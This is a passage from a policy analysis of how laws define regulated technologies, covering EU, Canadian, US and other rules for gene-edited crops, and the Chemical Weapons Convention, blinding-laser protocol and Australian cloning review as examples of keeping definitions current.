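| Sets of chromosomes | 2 | 6 |
| Limit for the whole plant | 40 | 120 |
| Genes a breeder could switch off completely, if a change on both chromosomes of a pair counts once | 40 | 40 |
| The same, if it counts twice | 20 | 20 |

The two crops are equal under either method of counting. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have allowed 20 changes in any plant, so a wheat breeder could have switched off only six genes completely, even under the more generous method. The European Food Safety Authority has until July 2028 to publish detailed guidance for applicants, and the method of counting is an obvious subject for it.

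The limits in Annex I, including the limit of 20 changes, apply to the plant that a developer submits. They do not cap the total number of changes in a crop, because descendants from ordinary crossing inherit category 1 status without a new check. A breeder could edit two tomato lines up to the limit, obtain the status for both, and cross them. Some descendants would then carry more edits than Annex I allows in a single application and still be in category 1. This follows from treating edited plants like conventional ones, which breeders may cross freely.

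### The gate and the power to amend

The definition of targeted mutagenesis does not specify a tool, so it covers CRISPR, its predecessors and any later method that changes DNA at chosen places. The Regulation does not cover methods that are neither targeted mutagenesis nor cisgenesis. For example, it would not apply to a new, faster alternative to radiation for causing random mutations. The old exemption might not apply either, because the method would have no long safety record. In that case, a plant with one harmless deletion would need full authorisation as a GMO if it were made with this method, but not if it were made with CRISPR.

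The Commission can adjust part of this scheme by delegated act, a change to the technical parts of an EU law that does not go through the full legislative process. It may amend the limits in Annex I, but only so far as advances in science justify it. It must first publish a report, with a review of the literature, showing that the limits no longer reflect what occurs in nature or conventional breeding. The report also has to show that plants within the new limits would resemble conventional ones both in their genetic changes and in their potential risk. Parliament or the Council can block the amendment within two months, which either can extend by another two. The power lasts five years and renews itself unless one of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time. (The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power over its compute threshold.)

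Better editing tools therefore do not by themselves justify raising the limits. A company that wants to insert 50 DNA letters of its own design has to show that nature or ordinary breeding does the same. The Commission also cannot change the most restrictive parts of the definition. Admitting a third technique or changing the list of excluded traits would require another EU law.

### Checking a plant before its release

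Developers need a decision on category 1 status before they run a field trial in the EU or, if they run none there, before they sell the product. For a trial, they apply to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report. Other member states and the Commission then have 20 days to object, and if none does, the authority decides within ten working days. For a product going straight to market, the European Food Safety Authority and the Commission have 30 working days each.

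For category 1 plants, officials check DNA sequences and documents against the definition, and the Regulation states that they do not assess risk. Britain's environment department, Defra (2026), summarises the reform as a "more streamlined approval process", which understates the change for category 1 because nobody approves these plants as safe.

According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the Regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026, but its rules on edited plants do not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, an edited plant remains subject to the old directive, however small the edit. The Commission still has to specify what developers must submit, and opened a consultation on this in August 2026.

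### Do size limits track risk?

Breeders and critics of genetic engineering both object to the 20-nucleotide limit, for opposite reasons. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation* warns that the faster regulatory route for simple edits may be too narrow. Spranger's argument implies that the limit is too loose, because a small change can have a large effect. Changing one nucleotide can switch off a gene or make a plant tolerate a herbicide. Twenty nucleotides are enough to encode six amino acids, which can alter what a protein binds to. The rules also allow deletions of any length, even though a deletion may remove an entire gene.

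Defenders of the limits can reply that their job is to identify plants like those that breeders already produce without any assessment. A rough calculation shows that a figure near 20 is not arbitrary for this purpose. If DNA were a random string of four letters, the expected number of places where a given sequence of *n* letters appears by chance in a genome of *G* letters, reading both strands, would be:

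2*G* / 4ⁿ

Bread wheat has about 16 billion letters of DNA across its three ancestral genomes. If those letters were in random order, a given 15-letter sequence would appear about 30 times on average, and a given 20-letter sequence about 0.03 times. Somewhere between these lengths, an inserted sequence becomes one that the plant probably doesn't already have. Real genomes are not random, and a sequence may behave differently in a new place, so the calculation supports only an order of magnitude.

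France's food safety agency criticised the proposed limits in 2023 because they were set without regard to what a change does. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that it was scientifically justified to treat plants within the limits as equivalent to conventional ones, in both potential risks and genetic changes. That answer is persuasive for single changes, each of which "could also occur naturally", but less so for combinations, where that description is generous. A particular one-letter mutation arises in roughly one plant in a hundred million per generation, and twenty chosen ones would never arise together by chance, although a patient breeder could combine some of them by crossing.

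In addition to the Annex I criteria, category 1 plants are still subject to general food law, including emergency powers to withdraw a product. If editing significantly changes a food's composition in a way that affects its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food needs a separate risk assessment as a "novel food". This assessment is based directly on the result of the editing, but it protects people who eat the plant, not the environment where it grows.

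If anyone challenges the Regulation in court, Spranger's constitutional argument will probably reappear. The challenge would be serious, because the Court based its 2018 and 2023 rulings partly on the precautionary principle, which also binds legislators. But those rulings do not determine the outcome. In both cases the Court was interpreting a directive that contained a test of safety record, and it did not decide what new laws the treaties would permit. EU judges also usually allow legislators wide discretion over complex scientific questions.

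### Shoppers, animals and microorganisms

Food from category 1 plants will carry no special label, so shoppers who object to gene editing will not be able to recognise it. The European Commission says that seed labels, a public database and the official catalogues of plant varieties provide transparency. Seed bags must be labelled "NGT-1" and carry an identification number, so farmers and food companies can keep their supply free of edited plants. Organic producers may not use category 1 plants, but unavoidable traces do not count as a breach.

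This protects the choices of businesses better than those of shoppers, who can buy organic food or trust a private label. The decision not to label food was a political choice about how to treat plants that legislators consider equivalent, and enforcement problems alone do not explain it. A compulsory food label would have been hard to police, because no test could expose a false one where the DNA is identical, but the EU adopted the seed label and the organic ban despite the same difficulty.

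The Regulation also applies only to plants. An edited pig or yeast remains subject to the old rules even if its only change is a single natural-looking deletion. The legislators explain that scientists know less about the safety of editing animals, fungi and microorganisms. This is a reason for caution about risk, but it does not solve the problem of detection, which is the same for a deletion in any species. A separate reform for microorganisms is under discussion. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, describes a proposal that would set specific provisions for genetically modified bacteria, fungi and viruses but keep cultured animal and plant cells under the general rules.

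### From CRISPR to a new definition

How long the repair took depends on when we date the arrival of gene editing. The most natural starting point is June 2012, when researchers published the method that made CRISPR a general tool. In the same year, the European Food Safety Authority issued an opinion on plants made with an earlier kind of editing enzyme.

| Step | Date | Time since June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
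| Court of Justice rules that new forms of mutagenesis are not exempt | 25 July 2018 | 6 years |
| Commission study finds the GMO rules unfit for some of these plants | 29 April 2021 | 8 years 10 months |
| Commission proposes a new law | 5 July 2023 | 11 years |
| Parliament and Council adopt it | 17 June 2026 | 14 years |
| The new rules apply | 17 July 2028 | 16 years |

Counting from the first edited plants in 2005 adds another seven years. Officials knew of the problem by 2007, when the Commission set up an expert group on new breeding techniques.

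People disagree about whether the old definition failed. Testbiotech thinks the law did what a precautionary law should, because it brought a powerful new technique under control before anyone had sold its products to European farmers. Breeders think it was over-inclusive, because it covered plants they could have produced by other means. On either view, the error that legislators eventually corrected was too much restriction, which helps explain why they took so long. The British Parliament acted in 19 days when the High Court left cloned human embryos unregulated in 2001, whereas the EU took almost eight years to adopt a new law after the Court of Justice placed gene-edited plants under full regulation in 2018. The delay hurt breeders, as well as farmers and consumers who might have wanted crops that were not yet on the market.

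## Regulating crops by their traits: Canada, the United States and others

Part V of Canada's Seeds Regulations, in force since 1996, requires authorisation for seed that is "novel", whatever method the breeder used, so Canada did not need a new law when gene editing arrived. The European Union, which had defined GMOs mainly by technique, did not adopt its new law, Regulation 2026/1388, until 2026. American officials describe their system as product-based, like Canada's, but in practice their main rule for engineered crops has depended on which tools the developer used.

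### What makes a plant novel in Canada

*Canada*, an article by the French GMO news service Inf'OGM, gives two conditions for a crop to count as a "plant with novel traits". The breeder must have deliberately introduced a trait that is new to cultivated populations of that species in Canada, and the plant must be capable of significantly harming the environment. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) judges possible harm by comparing the plant with its existing counterparts. It considers whether the plant could become a weed, pass genes to wild relatives, become or shelter a pest, harm other species, or reduce biodiversity.

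The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) leaves the first decision about novelty to breeders, who must apply its criteria and notify it if they think a plant is novel. They can ask for advice, but if they wrongly conclude that a plant is not novel, they send in no application and nothing alerts the agency to the mistake.

A conventionally bred plant can meet both conditions. The agency has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, more than 25 of which were bred by conventional methods. In Canada, these methods include treating cells or seeds with chemicals or radiation. The agency is concerned that a herbicide-tolerant crop can pass the trait to related weeds and encourage resistant ones, so it authorises such a crop only with a plan for managing these problems. A breeder who makes the same mutation with CRISPR needs the same authorisation.

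In 2013 Canada authorised a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from the American company Cibus, which promoted it as gene-edited. In 2020, when campaigners announced a test for the plant, Cibus said that the mutation had arisen by chance in cell culture. Canada required an authorisation either way, whereas under the European rules of the time the plant's legal status could depend on which account was true.

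### Complaints about novelty

The Canadian trigger covered gene editing from the start, but breeders found it hard to apply. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, plant developers asked the CFIA to clarify which plants the rules covered. "Novel" and "significant" are both matters of degree, and a trait stops being novel once enough farmers grow it.

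The flax breeder Gordon Rowland argued in 2009 that Canada's rule also discouraged mutation breeding, an older method, because a useful new trait might require an expensive safety assessment that other countries did not demand. This burden follows from ignoring technique. If the same trait carries the same risk however it was produced, an irradiated plant needs an assessment whenever an edited plant with that trait does.

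The CFIA consulted on clearer guidance in 2021 and published it in May 2023. The agency concluded that gene editing poses no inherent risk that would justify assessing every edited plant. Under the guidance, plants always need authorisation if they have a new, commercially viable herbicide tolerance or contain foreign DNA. Herbicide-tolerant plants without foreign DNA can have a shorter assessment. The guidance does not cover forest trees, new crop species or plants meant for natural environments, because the agency has less experience with them.

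Canada's foreign DNA category makes its system less purely trait-based than its reputation suggests. A plant with an inserted gene from another species needs an authorisation even if its trait is harmless. The agency requires this because it has assessed such plants for more than 25 years and does not consider them equivalent to conventional ones. Breeders can tell definitively whether the category covers a plant, and a laboratory can check, but it covers some plants solely because of their DNA.

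Health Canada, which assesses food, had published similar guidance in 2022. The law firm Torys (2022) notes that this guidance is not law. Officials can therefore revise it without Parliament's approval, but a court could interpret the regulations differently. The CFIA accepts that guidance cannot exempt anything the regulations cover. According to the Government of Canada, the last of the updates, on livestock feed, came in May 2024.

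Organic farmers objected for a different reason. Their standards forbid gene editing, but a regulator that ignores technique has no need to record how a crop was bred. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Chair’s Report to the Minister on the Industry-Government Technical Committee* describes the organic associations' concern that edited crops without foreign DNA or environmental risks would not count as novel. The government responded by working with the seed industry on telling buyers how breeders had produced a variety. The CFIA regards its job as safety and considers such market questions outside it.

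### The American plant-pest rule

In 1986 the White House decided that existing statutes were enough to regulate biotechnology. The resulting Coordinated Framework divides the work among three agencies. The Agriculture Department protects plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that plants produce, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees food. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the framework's central principle as regulating products by their characteristics and risks.

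The Agriculture Department regulates engineered crops through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which had to rely on statutes about plant pests. Its 1987 rules covered an engineered organism if a plant pest had supplied DNA, received it or carried it into the cell, or if APHIS had another reason to believe the organism was a pest. Developers needed permission to move or plant such an organism. Since 1993 they have been able to petition APHIS to release a plant from the rules by showing that it poses no plant-pest risk.

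Engineered maize and soybeans came under the plant-pest rules because of how developers made them, as Scientific American's *USDA Denies It Can Cut Genetically Modified Grass* explains, even though neither crop is a plant pest in any ordinary sense. Developers usually used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours on plants, to carry the new genes into the cells, and switched the genes on with DNA from a plant virus. The bacterium and the virus are both plant pests, so the rules covered nearly every engineered crop, although the statute behind them did not mention genetic engineering.

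### A lawn grass and a mushroom

The American company Scotts Miracle-Gro avoided both tools when it engineered Kentucky bluegrass, a common lawn grass, to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It used a "gene gun" to fire metal particles carrying the genes into the grass cells. The tolerance gene came from thale cress, a small plant that scientists often study, and other DNA came from rice and maize. In *Scotts Miracle-Gro Co.; Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered* (2011), APHIS agreed that neither the grass nor any of these source plants was a plant pest, so the rules did not apply.

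On the same day, APHIS decided not to regulate the grass as a noxious weed, a separate category for plants that damage crops or the environment. Pollack (2011) reported in the *New York Times* that Scotts would not need federal permits even for field trials, though a different engineered grass had escaped from the company's test plots and established itself in the wild. The unregulated grass had foreign genes and a trait that might make it harder to control. If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to insert the same genes, it would have needed permission.

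Scotts then took the same approach with tall fescue, another lawn grass. *Enhanced Turfgrass Quality Tall Fescue* (Shank, 2013), a letter to the agency, cited the bluegrass decision and announced field trials of the engineered fescue.

Gene editing widened the gap, because an edited crop may contain no added DNA. Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR to disable a gene that turns white button mushrooms brown. In April 2016 APHIS told him that the mushrooms contained no introduced genetic material and that it had no reason to think they were plant pests. FoodNavigator-USA's *What's a GMO?* (2016) contrasts them with Arctic apples, which also resist browning but went through a plant-pest risk assessment because their developer had inserted DNA.

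The mushroom was the best-known case but not the first. Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation* notes that plants made with older editing tools had already bypassed the department. Growing Produce's *Genetically Engineered Mushroom Avoids Regulation*, citing *Nature*, reports that about 30 organisms had done so in a few years.

The rules missed some plants with more worrying traits than the low-risk mushroom, and they covered harmless plants if a developer had used *Agrobacterium*. APHIS acknowledged in 2017 that its definition was both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation".

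### Sixteen years to a new rule, four years to lose it

APHIS announced in 2004 that it might revise the rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts what followed. A 2008 proposal would have covered plants that might become noxious weeds, whether or not the developer had used a plant pest. It drew more than 88,000 comments, and APHIS withdrew it in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, also covered potential noxious weeds but exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS withdrew it within ten months.

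The third attempt, which dropped the noxious-weed trigger, became law in May 2020 under the name SECURE. APHIS's *Revised Biotechnology Regulations (Previously SECURE Rule)* describes it as shifting focus from the method to the organism's properties. The rule's two main exemptions covered plants with a change that conventional breeding could have produced, such as a single substituted letter of DNA, and combinations of crop, trait and biochemical mechanism that APHIS had already reviewed and found safe. For any other engineered plant, the developer could ask APHIS to check whether the trait created a plausible plant-pest risk.

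The new rule was still not purely trait-based, because it applied only to genetically engineered organisms. Unlike Canada's rules, it did not cover a conventionally bred plant with the same risky trait.

Farm, food safety and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato set the rule aside, finding two failures in APHIS's reasoning. The agency had spent more than a decade explaining why it needed a weed trigger, then dropped the idea without addressing its own earlier concerns. It had also justified the conventional-breeding exemption by assuming that conventional crops pose acceptable risks. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in the agency's own records had called that assumption scientifically unjustified, and APHIS did not respond to it in the rule.

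Donato upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of crop, trait and mechanism, because APHIS had acknowledged contrary evidence and answered it with 30 years of risk assessments. He did not hold that a trigger based on traits was unlawful, so the agency might be able to adopt much of the same rule again if it gave better reasons.

The study that Donato relied on supports wider regulation than the groups' lawsuit could deliver. If nobody should assume that conventional crops are safe, regulators have a reason to examine the risky ones, as Canada does. The judgment instead restored the 1987 approach, with its gap for gene guns and gene editing. Donato wrote that "[t]he egg has been scrambled" and let stand the exemptions that at least 99 plants had received under the 2020 rule.

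### American rules since the judgment

APHIS restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. A developer can again ask "Am I Regulated?", as Yang and Scotts did, and an edited plant without pest DNA can again fall outside the rules. A crop made with *Agrobacterium* again needs a petition for every new "transformation event" (each separate insertion), even if APHIS has already reviewed the same gene in the same crop.

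Officials have tried to reduce this burden within the old framework. In July 2025 APHIS (2025) announced that it would first decide whether a plant was likely to pose a greater pest risk than its ordinary counterpart. If not, it would end the review, because it had no legal authority over the plant. *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that the agency sent an interim rule to the White House budget office in June 2026. The plan includes exemptions for plants the EPA already regulates and products APHIS has already reviewed.

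In a request for public comments published in May, the department also asked whether its plant-pest rules should continue to treat engineered plants differently from conventional ones, and whether its general rules on pests could replace the special ones (Federal Register, 2026). It said that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants. The request drew 1,153 comments.

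That change would make the trigger depend on the organism alone, but it might leave almost no crops to regulate. The statute's list of plant pests includes animals, bacteria, fungi, viruses, parasitic plants and similar organisms, but not ordinary crops. Crops came under the rules because the developers' tools linked them to a pest. Without that link, the department would need its power over noxious weeds, or a new statute, to keep regulating a plant like the bluegrass.

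The old trigger still applies to plants that are not pests. *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that APHIS released a chestnut tree from regulation on 28 August 2026. Its developers had used *Agrobacterium* to insert a wheat gene that helps the tree survive the fungus that killed billions of American chestnuts in the twentieth century. Their petition had been pending for more than six years, partly because they discovered in 2023 that they had confused two lines of the tree.

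### Argentina, England, Australia and New Zealand

Several countries start with technique and then test the result. Argentina adopted such a procedure in 2015. A developer who has used gene editing or a similar method asks the biosafety commission whether the plant contains a "new combination of genetic material", a phrase from the international treaty on trade in GMOs. Officials look for a stable insertion of one or more genes or DNA sequences, and if they find none, the plant is not a GMO. A developer who used a foreign gene temporarily has to show that it is gone. The commission has 60 days to answer. Developers can also ask about a plant they have only designed, so they can learn the likely regulatory cost before they invest.

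Under England's Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, a plant is "precision bred" if each change that modern biotechnology made to it could also have come from traditional breeding or natural processes. Precision-bred plants have been subject to lighter rules since November 2025. The Act sets no maximum number of changes and doesn't exclude herbicide tolerance, so the edited oilseed rape that Regulation 2026/1388 puts in its stricter category could qualify for the lighter rules in England.

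In 2025, Food Standards Australia New Zealand, which writes food rules for both countries, changed its definition of genetically modified food from food produced using gene technology to food from an organism whose genome contains "novel DNA". Australia has a separate law on growing genetically modified plants, which since 2019 has exempted edited plants only if the developer supplied no DNA template to guide the repair of the cut DNA. A plant edited with a template could therefore be regulated as a GMO when grown in Australia, even if its harvest did not count as genetically modified food.

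The table applies these rules to four versions of a food crop. "US" means the plant-pest rules now in force.

| Crop | Canada | US | Argentina | England | Australian and New Zealand food standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New herbicide tolerance from chemical mutation | Covers | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover | Does not cover |
| The same mutation from gene editing, with no added DNA left | Covers | Does not cover | Does not cover | Covers, under lighter rules | Does not cover |
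| A thale cress gene inserted with a gene gun and no pest DNA | Covers | Does not cover | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| The same gene inserted with *Agrobacterium* | Covers | Covers | Covers | Covers | Covers |

The last two crops could have the same trait and nearly the same DNA, and the American rule is the only one that treats them differently. The first crop falls under the Canadian rule alone.

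### Evidence on time, cost and who develops crops

American review times give some idea of how much the trigger matters to a developer. APHIS took 291 days to answer Scotts about the bluegrass and 166 days to answer Yang about the mushroom, while the chestnut petition took years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department reported that under the 2020 rule, certain reviews averaged about 41 days and small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants.

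These figures are not a fair test of the 2020 rule. A developer with an easy case could choose a quick route, so the average depends on which plants people submitted as well as how fast officials worked. The American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update* says that more than 200 crops went through the 2020 procedures in four years, whereas Canada has authorised just over 120 plants since the 1990s. But the American total includes requests about plants that needed no permission, and the Canadian total omits plants whose breeders decided they were not novel.

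The best-known cost estimate comes from a 2022 survey of large seed companies by the consultancy AgbioInvestor, done for an industry association. It put the average cost of bringing a new genetically engineered trait to market at $115 million and the time at 16.5 years, with regulation accounting for more than a third of the cost. The survey covered successful products intended for sale in many countries, so it cannot be used to work out what any one country's definition costs. The companies that supplied the figures also have an interest in lighter regulation.

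Agustina Whelan and two colleagues compared the edited products submitted during the first four years of Argentina's consultation procedure with the GMOs the country had approved earlier. Large multinationals had dominated the GMO approvals, whereas smaller companies and public institutes submitted most of the edited products, which also had a wider range of traits. The three researchers, who worked within the Argentine regulatory system, called their analysis preliminary.

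Lighter rules probably explain some of this difference, because a small institute can afford a 60-day consultation more easily than a full GMO dossier. But CRISPR is cheap and easy to use, and would have attracted smaller developers under any rules. The study also compared early-stage products with finished ones, many of which had passed years of testing that the newer products had not yet undergone. None of these numbers measure safety, which would require counting the harmful plants that each trigger caught or missed.

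### Screening every new variety

In *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, published in *Science*, Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators stop sorting plants by technique altogether. They argue that the distinction between engineered and conventional crops made some sense in the 1980s but is no longer scientifically defensible. Under their proposal, developers would compare the molecules of a new variety with those of varieties already in use. They could examine its DNA, gene activity, proteins and the other substances it makes. A variety with no unfamiliar differences would need no safety testing. Regulators would require tests if a difference suggested a hazard or if its significance was unknown.

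A trait-based trigger for regulation would cover a conventionally bred potato with an unexpected toxin but exempt a gene-edited potato that matched existing ones. It would also apply to breeding methods that nobody has invented yet, because regulators would not have to judge how the breeder worked.

The cost of screening depends partly on when it happens. According to the CFIA, a breeding programme commonly starts with 8,000 to 12,000 plants and ends with two to four lines good enough to become varieties. Screening only those final lines would keep the number of tests small, and DNA sequencing has become cheap. Measuring proteins and other substances costs more because their levels vary with soil and weather, so a breeder would need samples from several places and seasons. Someone would also have to build and maintain a reference collection for each crop. Breeders of minor crops, who now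 face no such requirement in most countries, would bear a new cost for varieties that have rarely caused harm.

The harder problem is deciding which differences matter. If a screen measures *m* substances and each has a probability *q* of falling outside the normal range by chance, then the probability that a harmless variety fails on at least one, assuming that the measurements are independent, is:

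1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If regulators tested 1,000 substances and set the normal range for each to include 95% of existing varieties, a harmless new variety would fail on about 50 of them and almost never pass. If the range included 99.99%, about one harmless variety in ten would still fail. A wider range also makes it easier to miss a real hazard. Regulators would therefore have to choose limits, much as the EU did when it chose 20 nucleotides, and they would still need to know what each substance does.

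### Is "product versus process" a false choice?

The American policy scholar Jennifer Kuzma argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the dispute over whether to regulate products or processes was holding up a more useful debate about risks and values. The national rules support part of her criticism, because almost all of them combine the two approaches. Canada always requires an authorisation for foreign DNA, England applies its outcome test only to plants made with modern biotechnology, and the United States adopted a product-based principle and then a rule based on the tools used.

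A regulator has to decide which plants to examine and what to look for in them, and some of the confusion comes from using one label for both decisions. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences study treated them separately. It found that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding, but called the technique a "useful and justifiable regulatory trigger". The two positions are consistent because a technique can be a convenient way to select plants for inspection even if the danger lies in their traits.

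How a rule combines technique and traits affects which plants it covers, so calling the choice between them false goes too far if it implies that the mixture makes no difference. The American rule applied only if the developer had engineered the organism and, in most cases, used a plant pest. A developer could escape the rule by avoiding either, as Scotts did by using a gene gun. Under Canada's guidance, falling into any one category is enough, so a plant without foreign DNA can still need an authorisation for its herbicide tolerance or another risky trait. Scotts's bluegrass would have needed one on two grounds, its foreign genes and its herbicide tolerance.

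## Keeping a definition current: open-ended purposes, lists, reviews and expiry dates

The lawmakers who exempted mutagenesis or banned nuclear transfer used terms that fitted the science they knew. Better foresight would have prevented some of the later trouble, but a legislature can also assume that its definition will go out of date and plan for that. It can ban a purpose without specifying the methods, ban anything designed to have a certain effect, order a review, set an expiry date, or let an agency change the definition.

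### A purpose clause and a list in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production.

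Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a shell. Purpose is hard to prove, so the clause also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose, which rules out holding hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks.

The Convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for weapons, and the other two list chemicals with more uses outside weapons. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, which requires something more definite than a purpose, but they do not determine what counts as a weapon.

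### Novichok agents in 2018 and 2019

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they did not want to expose their intelligence sources or publicise a new class of weapon. Their omission from the original Schedule 1 was therefore not due to poor foresight. A former Soviet chemist later published the agents' structures in a book, and the OPCW's scientific advisers discussed the agents in 2011 but could not verify the published information.

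In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attack was illegal under the purpose clause even though the agent wasn't on any schedule. But because of that omission, governments had not been required to declare laboratories that made it.

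In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia proposed five groups of chemicals the next month, including some that the US Army had once studied. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the first proposal and rejected the second. Any member can object within 90 days, and Russia did, so the question went to the annual conference of all members. Russia then dropped from its proposal the one group that the OPCW's staff had found unsuitable, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date the changes took effect, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

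The two sides had disagreed about how broadly to describe the chemicals. The joint proposal defined each family by a common core with four variable parts. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, estimates how many molecules fit such a description. Two of the parts have 880 possible forms each, and the other two have 386,760 combinations between them, even without counting ring-shaped forms:

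880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion

Russia's version covered only seven chemicals from the same families and would have left out their close relatives. Russia objected that the broader description might include substances of low toxicity. Another Russian entry, which the conference accepted, listed a single compound.

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedule took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent that the schedule did not list. The OPCW reported that the molecule combined features of two new entries, one of which covers only a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April that listing one compound without related compounds left a dangerous loophole. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete and that governments should reaffirm the purpose clause.

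A late listing can also miss the sites that inspectors would most like to see. Governments did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. If the demolition was finished before June 2020, the new entries did not require Russia to declare the site.

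### Disputes over permitted purposes and natural toxins

The purpose clause is weakest where a permitted purpose is vague. In October 2002 Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* puts the deaths from the chemicals at 125. Russia could call this law enforcement, a permitted purpose that the Convention does not define.

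Members took 19 years to settle the point. In December 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which rejects such use as a form of law enforcement. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, and told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine. The decision does not restrict farmers or drug companies, because it concerns only the use of these chemicals as aerosols by police and similar forces. Shulgin's complaint would be a serious objection to a ban on the chemicals themselves.

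A second dispute began in February 2026. The *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, published by the Government of Sweden (2026), announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier. Russia replied that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Russian envoy argued that only the separate treaty on biological and toxin weapons applies to toxins, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*.

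The Convention's wording counts against this argument. Its definition covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and Schedule 1 has always included two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But a broad definition cannot establish who poisoned someone, and inspectors need a government's cooperation to find out.

### What the ban on blinding lasers leaves out

In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The US Army was then developing lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale, but no army was known to have used them widely in battle. The protocol took effect in 1998.

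Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by adding another function. To be covered, a weapon must meet all three tests of technique (lasers), purpose (the design) and outcome (permanent blindness).

The words "specifically designed" keep the ban from covering lasers that armies already used to measure distances and guide bombs. These lasers can also blind people, but the protocol exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate military use. Two lasers of equal power can have a different legal status depending on what they were designed to do, and the evidence of that is in design documents, manuals and training materials, which armies rarely publish.

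The protocol defines "permanent blindness" as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision, to worse than 20/200. Someone with 20/200 vision has to be within 20 feet to read a sign that most people can read from 200. Because vision is measured with both eyes open, a weapon designed to destroy the sight of one eye might be legal. Dazzlers, which are meant to blind people for seconds or minutes, are legal. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some of its crew with a laser. Unless the laser was designed to blind permanently, the protocol's ban would not apply.

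"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It excludes people looking through binoculars or a gun sight, who are in more danger because the lenses gather light. Binoculars with front lenses 50 millimetres wide can send about 50 times as much laser light into the eye as would enter a wide-open pupil 7 millimetres across:

(50 / 7)² ≈ 51

The protocol bans using or transferring blinding lasers, but not developing, making or storing them, and it does not provide for inspections. Its wording covers new kinds of laser without amendment, but not devices that blind people by other means. No army is known to have deployed a prohibited laser on a large scale since 1995. The ban is probably part of the reason, although dazzlers also gave armies a legal alternative for many of the same tasks.

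### Compulsory review in Australia

When the Australian Parliament passed its cloning and embryo research laws in 2002, it required an independent review to begin after two years and report within three. In 2005 the government appointed a committee of six under John Lockhart, a former judge. The committee received more than 1,000 written submissions and reported that December with 54 recommendations. It recommended keeping the ban on cloning children but allowing scientists to create cloned embryos for research under licence. The 2002 law had made creating such embryos a crime. The committee also proposed the new definition of an embryo that Parliament later adopted in modified form.

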